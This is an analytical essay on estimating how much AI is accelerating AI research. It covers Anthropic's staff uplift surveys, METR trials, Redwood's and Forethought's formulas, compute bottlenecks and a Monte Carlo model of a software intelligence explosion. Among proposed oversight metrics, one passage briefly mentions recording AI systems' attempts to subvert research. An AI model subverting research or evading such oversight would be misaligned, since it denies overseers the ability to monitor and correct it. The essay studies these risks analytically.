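Anthropic also argued that any acceleration that led to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, and so would not show that Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, draws the opposite conclusion. If weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. Redwood is right, but its objection matters only if AI did contribute to the earlier gains.

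### What "four times as productive" could mean

Redwood's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the figure of 4 refers to. In the strictest sense, which Cotra uses, AI helps as much as if all staff did four hours' work every hour, including in meetings. In a weaker sense, AI helps as much as making the company four times as large. In a third, last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

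The third question is probably the easiest to answer, but the answers overstate the uplift if AI has changed what people choose to do. Suppose an engineer's work this week would have taken four weeks without AI, and that with only one week she would have done just the most valuable quarter of it. If each of the other three quarters is half as valuable as that one, AI has raised the value of her week's output from 1 to 2.5, not 4.

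Surveys can also miss gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers may stop counting an automated task as part of their job, and so stop reporting the time it saves them. People who are used to AI may also expect a larger gain before they call it a boost.

Redwood's low-confidence guess for Anthropic's uplift in the strictest sense was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. If the post's author came to believe that an uplift of 4 was right in this sense, his median forecast for AI that can automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

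### Outside evidence on self-reports

Cunningham and colleagues report that METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so a better model may explain part of the gap between 2 and 4. Differences in who was surveyed or what they were asked could explain the rest. Both surveys are weak in that respondents have to guess how they would have worked without AI.

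METR's randomized trial of early-2025 tools is the best-known evidence that such guesses can be badly wrong. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They overestimated their productivity with AI by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5.

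The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The error in perception may have changed too, but nobody should assume it has gone away.

When METR tried to update the trial, it ran into a selection problem, and in February 2026 it announced a change of design. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they would have disliked doing by hand. AI probably helps most on these tasks, so leaving them out biases the result downwards. Suppose each task takes an hour without AI, and AI makes half of the tasks three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. The true uplift is 1.7, but if developers withhold all the tasks that AI makes three times as fast, the trial measures 1.2.

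### The share of the work that AI speeds up

Even an accurate uplift may apply to only part of a researcher's work. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the share of the work that AI doesn't accelerate limits the overall speed-up. If AI makes 50 per cent of the work four times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6. If it makes 80 per cent four times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.2), or 2.5. However fast AI makes the affected part, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 2 in the first case or 5 in the second.

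The share s must describe how people spent their time before they had AI. In the first example, coding took half of the week and now takes 0.125 out of 0.625, or 20 per cent of working time. Putting today's 20 per cent into the formula would give 1.2 instead of 1.6. With today's share, the correct calculation is a weighted average, 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, which gives 1.6.

Waiting for experiments has a similar effect. If a project takes four days of work and six days of waiting for training runs, a fourfold uplift in the work shortens the project from ten days to seven, a speed-up of about 1.4. Researchers can work on other projects while they wait, which recovers some of the loss until the experiments use up the available compute. Analysts usually represent this limit by giving labour an elasticity below 1. They then have to leave waiting time out of s to avoid counting it twice.

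### From faster research to faster progress

Redwood Research published the kind of conversion that Anthropic kept private:

progress speed-up = 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3.

The 0.55 is the weight of labour relative to experimental compute. The 2/3 is the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which the uplift does not affect. A fourfold uplift therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.75.

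All of these constants are judgements. Redwood considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, and the choice matters a good deal:

| Uplift | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.55 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (low end of METR's survey) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 (high end of METR's survey) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Mythos Preview survey) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

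By this formula, an uplift of about 5.3 would double the pace of progress, while Anthropic estimates that doubling it would take an uplift of roughly 40. To match Anthropic's estimate, the weight of labour would have to be about 0.25, just outside Redwood's range. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different time spans. Redwood calculates the immediate effect and sets aside how ideas get harder to find, whereas Anthropic mentions diminishing returns as one reason why doubling productivity does not double progress. Redwood also allows that the survey might mostly capture a general impression, in which case a reported uplift of 40 need not mean that anyone works 40 times as fast.

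None of the figures in the table corrects for self-report bias or for work that AI doesn't speed up. In a central case, staff overestimate their uplift by a factor of 1.25, and the true uplift applies to 65 per cent of their work. The reported uplift of 4 then becomes 3.2 on the affected work and 1.8 across the whole job. With a labour weight of 0.55, algorithmic research goes 1.4 times as fast and total progress 1.26 times as fast. The next table varies one input at a time. Its ranges are illustrative, apart from Redwood's range for labour and the upper figure for overestimation, which comes from METR's trial.

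| Input | Range | Progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation by staff | 1.5 to 1 | 1.22–1.30 |
| Share of work affected | 50% to 80% | 1.17–1.37 |
| Weight of labour | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.13–1.34 |
| All three together | Least to most favourable | 1.08–1.60 |

The same survey answer is therefore consistent with AI adding 8 per cent or 60 per cent to the pace of progress. For small speed-ups, the addition is roughly the product of three factors, which are the share of progress due to algorithms, the weight of labour, and the natural logarithm of the uplift across the whole job. If an analyst overestimates each factor by 25 per cent, the estimated addition will be 1.25³ times the true one, or almost double.

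Self-report bias matters least here, because the later steps shrink it. Raising the reported uplift by half raises the pace of algorithmic research by a factor of at most 1.5^0.55, an increase of 25 per cent. The weight of labour matters more as uplift grows. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the pace of research by 1.7 when the uplift is 4 and by 2.7 when it is 12.

The wording of the question affects the result more than any single row of the table. If Anthropic's staff had already averaged over their whole job, the Amdahl correction is unnecessary and the central result rises from 1.26 to 1.60. Anthropic could easily remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the question.

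### Anthropic's later findings

Anthropic's conclusions hardly changed for a few months. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was much worse at AI research than the company's engineers and that the model's abilities followed the expected trend. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

The estimates then rose. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more. A later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. METR's November estimate, which also included further unreleased models, was 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

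By this time, progress had nearly doubled while staff were reporting a twelvefold uplift, far below 40. This suggests Anthropic's April conversion was too pessimistic. The test is rough, because METR's figure compares Anthropic with its own recent past rather than with an Anthropic without AI. Much of the newest models' improvement also came from research done with earlier ones.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, as METR thinks, its contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's confidence interval gives 1.4 to 2.4. Cotra wrote that the report and the policy suggested to her that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy gives doubling only as an example, so a contribution of 1.7 could be on either side of the threshold.

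Anthropic had not announced a conclusion when METR published its report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat quotes him as promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

### The laboratories' own measures of automation

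Anthropic's automation index describes who does the work. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The share of work Claude leads rose from zero in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. About 90 per cent of the research and development involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks of work under close human direction. Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering.

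Neither share measures how much more research gets done, since Claude may do some work that nobody would otherwise have done. The index could also understate AI's effect if Claude removed a bottleneck that had held up many other tasks. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which may bias the ratings in ways that outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI's measure is the share of its research compute used for internal coding, which rose 100-fold. Since no share can exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. It could have grown from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would have very different implications. The measure also counts compute used on failed attempts the same as compute used on useful work.

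Anthropic also compares its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This comes closer to measuring the judgement that research depends on, but a win rate doesn't show how much time or compute the better decisions save.

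### Proposals for better measurements

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers. They do not expect any single metric to track automation perfectly, and recommend using several with different weaknesses. Several of the 14 would help with the conversions described above.

To measure the share of work affected, they suggest software that records how researchers divide their time between activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. This would be more reliable than memory, but it would not capture mental effort or thinking away from the screen, and staff might object to the monitoring. It would also need records from before AI changed the work, because Amdahl's law uses the share of time each activity took then.

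One proposed randomized trial would compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together on the same research tasks. The comparison could show whether people still add anything, which a survey of AI users cannot test. The results would depend on the participants' skill, and trials from different years would be hard to compare.

They also propose repeating staff surveys regularly, with separate questions for each kind of task. Suggested questions include how many hours AI saves each week and how much faster AI progress will be over the next six months. Asking both would show whether staff expect their personal gains to carry over to the whole company.

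Reporting the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency would avoid most of the conversions, because that figure measures the result of research. A company would still have to work out how much of the improvement came from AI, and the figure would not show whether the best achievable performance was rising.

Company accounts could provide two further measures. The first is how compute is divided among training, experiments, internal use of AI and serving customers. If internal use grows faster than customer use, automation is a more likely explanation than general business growth. The second is compute's share of research spending, which can rise without any automation. If a company spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on other research costs, adding a $1 billion training run raises the share from 67 to 75 per cent. Interpreting this share therefore requires knowing how the compute was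 divided.

The other proposals mostly concern oversight. They include counting the defects in AI-written work, recording attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and listing the actions that AI may take without human approval. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report them confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

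Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the metrics are lagging indicators. They also warn that a company could automate nearly all of its research while a single human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but could greatly accelerate progress. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that such numbers are hard to act on because nobody knows which value indicates too much risk.

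The most useful proposal for estimating the feedback factor comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who call for a randomized trial of access to a more capable model. The trial would measure how much a better model raises researchers' productivity, which is close to what the threshold calculation requires. Every participant could keep using AI, so the trial would avoid much of the selection problem that METR encountered.

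The trial would work best with models several ECI points apart. Suppose task times typically vary by a factor of 2.7 (a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms). A company would then need about 800 tasks with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent gain from a single point. If the models were four points apart and each point brought the same gain, about 50 tasks with each would be enough, fewer than METR used in its 2025 trial. But the company's trial, like the surveys, would measure only people's own work.

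## Returns to research and the compute bottleneck

A trial of this kind would help estimate p, the research response, but not r, the return to research. The calibration set r at 1 by dividing one growth rate by another, and it combined staff and experimental compute into a single index of effort. Other defensible choices at either step can change the answer completely, and the available data do not show which choice is right.

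### Estimating the return to research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the same relation between effort and discovery as the calibration, and compares four estimation methods. The simplest is dividing growth rates, which works best when effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily for a long time. The others are linear regression, maximum likelihood (which finds the parameters that make the observed history most probable) and Bayesian inference (which can give an estimate even from a single observation).

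Dividing efficiency growth by input growth can give a misleading r, as the chess program Stockfish shows. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and his co-authors also estimated r by maximum likelihood from 255 separate measurements of efficiency and got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With their fitted parameters, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent, so most of the observed growth was temporary. If the calibration's r were too high by the same factor of three, f would be 0.19 instead of 0.56.

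Even a long data series may not be enough to estimate r precisely. One estimate for the whole US economy used yearly data on productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two rose together so closely that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of research effort from the effect of problems getting harder. The estimate of r, which is the first effect divided by the second, is 0.25, but its standard error is in principle infinite because the denominator is uncertain and could be close to zero. The data do not even rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

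For the fields closest to AI, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over about two decades or less. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers, and used Bayesian inference with a very broad prior, which had a 90 per cent range for r of 0.03 to 37.

| Field | Median r | 90 per cent range | Dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
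| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions are compatible), 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints), 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

Three of the four ranges include 1. The ranges are also too narrow, because they leave out the possibility that the model is wrong or that counting authors is a poor measure of effort. The one field whose range is entirely above 1 has the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred its rate of progress, a doubling every two years, from another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

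The estimate of r depends just as much on how research effort is measured. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, so an r of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. A new field starts small, so its author count grows faster than the wider research community whose ideas it uses. If the research that contributed to computer vision grew only half as fast as the author count, r would be 2.9.

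Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the paper-counting method to language models and found a central value above those for computer vision and reinforcement learning. They then tried a measure based on OpenAI's own growth since late 2022. In logarithms per year, they put the growth of compute at 1.3, of staff at 0.85 and of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1. With compute making up two-thirds of research effort,

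r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This calculation leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. It also assumes steady progress, an assumption that fails for Stockfish.

### Adjusting borrowed estimates

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the policy research group Forethought, adapts these estimates to the case where AI does all AI research. It gives most weight to the value of 1.4 for computer vision and adds a rough check from algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 per cent a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, which suggests an r of 4.

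The report then adjusts r upward twice. Fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main stage of training multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Better software gives models new abilities as well as reducing the compute needed for existing ones, which might double r again. The resulting best guess is about 1 to 4. The report then lowers this range to about 0.5 to 2 because past progress relied on growing compute, and the scenario holds compute fixed.

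That last step largely determines the conclusion. If both ranges are 90 per cent ranges of log-normal distributions, the chance that r exceeds 1 is 95 per cent before the reduction and 50 per cent after it. The report gives good reasons for some reduction but no measurement of its size.

How much it matters whether r is above or below 1 depends on the length of time considered. If AI does all the research and the amount it does grows in proportion to software quality, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite improvement in under three months.

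Forethought's r differs from the calibration's. It describes the whole loop, because Forethought counts any gain in a model's abilities as an improvement in software. The calibration represents abilities separately, with p and k, so putting an r of 2 from Forethought's range into r × p × k would count gains in ability twice.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

All these estimates come from periods when staff and compute grew together. Automation would increase research labour much faster than the compute needed for experiments. The effect on progress would then depend on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage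 of compute, whereas below 1 they are complements and a shortage of either limits progress.

Take a laboratory with one unit each of labour, L, and experimental compute, E, and give them equal weights. The standard formula for research effort is

effort = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is a number below 1 and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). At the start, effort is 1. Suppose automation then supplies unlimited labour while E stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and effort approaches

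(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort can at most double, as in Amdahl's law with half of the work accelerated. With an elasticity of about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and effort can grow by a factor of at most 2⁵ = 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this value of ρ and puts the maximum speed-up of software progress at about 30. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit.

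| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 4 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 330 | No limit |

The exponent −1/ρ equals 1/(1 − elasticity) − 1, which is the gain formula with the elasticity in place of f, minus 1. The gain formula is already very sensitive when its input is near 1, and the limit is even more sensitive because the formula appears in its exponent. Raising the elasticity from 0.85 to 0.90 raises the limit from 51 to 512.

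With four times the labour, however, the rows hardly differ, so observing laboratories at today's level of uplift will reveal little about what would happen with a thousand times the labour. The limit also depends on the weights. Raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the limit at an elasticity of 0.83 from 32 to 7.6 (1.5⁵).

### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 yearly observations, from between 2014 and 2024, cover staff numbers, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period. If laboratories responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are substitutes.

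In the first version of their model, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 per cent more compute per employee.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments a laboratory can afford. As models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as firms do when they cannot replace an input that is getting more expensive. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

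Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Compute as the input | Large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is fair for the second version, but the estimate in the first column crosses 1 when compute prices are calculated differently. At 0.89, with equal weights, the maximum speed-up would be about 275, whereas at 2.58 there is no maximum.

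The condition for self-sustaining acceleration differs between the columns. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers, with compute held fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. If it is below 1, r does not matter in the long run, and acceleration requires past discoveries to make new ones easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this requirement fairly implausible, since progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. A large temporary speed-up is still possible with an elasticity below 1, as the limit of 32 shows.

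An elasticity of 1 is a common compromise. Ho and Whitfill use it as a baseline with a weight of one-third for labour, which divides each of their estimates of r by three and brings the central values below 1. Giving labour a one-third weight in the calibration makes the same correction, so an analyst should apply it only once. Forethought also allows for fixed compute when it reduces r to between 0.5 and 2, so adding a separate bottleneck would count that constraint twice. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* keeps experimental compute constant, so it needs a range for r that already includes this allowance.

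Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their two versions. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changes its estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, which should not happen if the version is correct. The second depends heavily on a guess about research compute, which laboratories do not publish. Whitfill and Wu took The Information's report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The second version's almost perfect fit to the data is weak evidence for it, because the assumed ratio puts training compute on both sides of the equation.

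The dispute is largely about how small an informative experiment can be. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. More efficient algorithms should also let the same chips run more experiments of a given kind. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, efficiency gains enlarge the best models and the experiments in equal proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size raises the pace of research once, but removing the bottleneck would require AI researchers to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

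*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still treats experimental compute as a possible strong complement to research labour, but it models only the replacement of human labour by AI and leaves a full account of compute to future work.

### Algorithmic progress that needs larger models

Fixed compute could also slow progress if the proportion of compute that a better algorithm saves depends on scale. The estimates of r assume that this proportion is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption against an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

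The researchers removed individual improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the change of basic design described below, gave a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined saving was a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

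They then trained models of several sizes using the Transformer, which underlies current language models, and the LSTM, which preceded it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and data multiplies this by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. The first two factors, which both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total when measured in logarithms.

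An old discovery can therefore keep raising measured efficiency as companies train larger models. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers, each with an added feature that halves the compute it needs. Efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against Transformers without the feature.

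An r estimated from past growth is therefore too high for a forecast that holds compute fixed. Suppose half of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, measured in logarithms, came from using existing discoveries at larger scales. That half would stop when training compute stopped growing. The calibration's r would fall from 1 to 0.5, and f from 0.56 to 0.28. k would not change to compensate, because better algorithms would actually add fewer ECI points each year.

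Fixed compute could also cause laboratories to miss discoveries. Some methods show little benefit in small models, and a laboratory might reject them without testing them at the scale where they work. But a forecast that holds compute fixed would assume the scale of today's largest models, where a new design could still bring a large gain at once, although that gain would not keep growing.

The figure of 88 per cent is uncertain because it extrapolates a very long way from experiments whose largest models had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The work stops at 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent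 to a tenfold increase in training compute. The results are good evidence that efficiency gains can depend on scale, but they do not show how much of the progress at AI companies since 2023 depends on scale.

### Averaging models that disagree

An analyst who cannot choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions and averages their elasticities with equal weights gets 1.24, a value that both versions give evidence against. This average is about two standard errors below the first estimate and three above the second, using the larger of the reported standard errors.

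The combined distribution has two humps, one around 2.58 and the other around zero. Only about 3 per cent of it lies between 0.9 and 1.5. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 16 per cent in that range and peaks between the humps.

The problem is worse for the predicted increase in research effort. With a thousand times the labour, equal weights and fixed compute, the first version implies a 330-fold increase and the second almost none. The mean is about 165, which neither version predicts. A 90 per cent interval from 1 to 330 would suggest that everything in between is plausible, when the answer is probably close to one end or the other.

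The median is no more reliable here. The median gain hardly depended on the spread when f was the only uncertainty, but with two rival models it jumps from 1 to 330 as the weight on the first version passes 50 per cent. The mean changes more gradually and is about 100 when that weight is 30 per cent, but it averages two incompatible forecasts.

Reporting each model's result separately, along with its weight, is more informative and lets readers who disagree with the weights substitute their own. The 27 observations don't justify a precise weight. More data of the same kind would mostly narrow each hump of the distribution, while better evidence would mostly shift probability from one hump to the other.

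### Experiments that could separate the models

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistical work on existing data has yielded most of what it can, and that experiments would now be more useful. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve algorithms. This would directly test whether compute is a bottleneck, since researchers with little compute would still make good progress if thinking can replace running experiments.

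The groups' compute budgets would have to differ a great deal for a trial to distinguish between elasticities of substitution. With equal weights, halving a group's compute would reduce its output to 71 per cent of normal at an elasticity of 1 and to 73 per cent at 2.58. No trial of realistic size could detect that difference. A tenfold cut would reduce output to 10 per cent of normal if experiments were irreplaceable, 18 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, 32 per cent at 1 and 46 per cent at 2.58.

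A second proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of designs did this and had mixed results. The other improvements they tested together gave roughly the same benefit at every size they tried, but the Transformer's advantage grew with size. A laboratory could therefore rely on small experiments to judge many minor improvements and still misjudge a rare major one.

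Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data, because a large share would make them less confident that software could accelerate by itself. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on this, but they cite a comparison in which most older web text datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while the creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

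Testing whether a method works at the scale of the largest models requires enough compute to train one, which only a few companies have, so Ho and Whitfill doubt that these experiments will settle the question. Whitfill and Wu still plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution.

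## A Monte Carlo model of fully automated AI research

Until someone runs such experiments, forecasts have to rely on ranges that analysts choose. Davidson and Houlden chose such ranges for a Monte Carlo simulation, which Forethought published in August 2025. The simulation starts when AI has fully automated AI research and estimates how much progress would follow from better software alone.

In the model, full automation means replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. From then on, compute stays fixed and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. "Software" covers every source of progress, including data, except compute. Software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

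Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They began with Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shortened this to six to allow for improvements made after pretraining. They then halved that to three, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so one year of overall progress is worth two years of software progress, or eight doublings.

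### The initial speed-up

The first uncertain input is how much faster software progress becomes on the day full automation arrives. Forethought compares several estimates:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total | 10 |
| Asking the same question about each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much a cut in compute would slow them down | 21 |
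| Listing specific gains, as in the scenario *AI 2027* | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman researcher |
| A simple economic formula | 15 |

The economic formula gives labour a weight of 0.5, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With an elasticity of 0.6 for parallel work, the extra researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Multiplying the two factors gives a total speed-up of about 15.

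Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32. Their median of 8 is lower than most of these estimates because they expect earlier AI systems to have already made some of the easier discoveries. The distribution is log-uniform, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The low median is a judgement, but a sensible precaution, since most of the evidence is people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced.

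### The return to research

For r, they start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after pretraining (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
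| Returns decline before full automation arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the nine-month doubling time behind the computer vision estimate to the 16 months that OpenAI found when it held performance fixed. The other adjustments depend more on judgement. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5.

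The final distribution for r is again log-uniform, ranging from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6. This gives a 58 per cent chance that r is above 1. That chance depends heavily on each adjustment. Without the factor of 2 for capability, the median would be 0.6 and the chance 27 per cent. Without the factor of 9/16, the median would be 2.1 and the chance 84 per cent.

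The width of the range is easier to defend. If the starting value and the five adjustments each had an independent error of about 30 per cent, the range for r would be roughly this wide. An error of 30 per cent is modest for judgements of this kind. As a check, Forethought also estimates r from gains in the efficiency of running models, ignoring gains in capability, and gets about 1 to 2.

### The distance to the limits of software

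The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought estimates this in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training efficiency, using human learning as a halfway point. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. If training an AI that can automate research takes 10^28, software could improve by four orders of magnitude before matching human learning. Forethought allows for two to six orders of magnitude.

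To estimate how much better than human learning an AI's training could be, they list seven possible improvements:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 |
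| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ends give 14. Davidson and Houlden considered 14 extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They treated every value in this range as equally likely. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the limits are 6 to 16 years of ordinary progress away.

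Combining all the low ends and all the high ends assumes that the errors all go in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range is log-uniform, about 90 per cent of the totals lie between 10 and 16 orders of magnitude. Given these ranges, the limits are probably further away than the median of 11 suggests. But a gain of 11 orders of magnitude would be far larger than any on record. Epoch found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and did not find a much larger gain over any period.

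### How growth changes with each doubling

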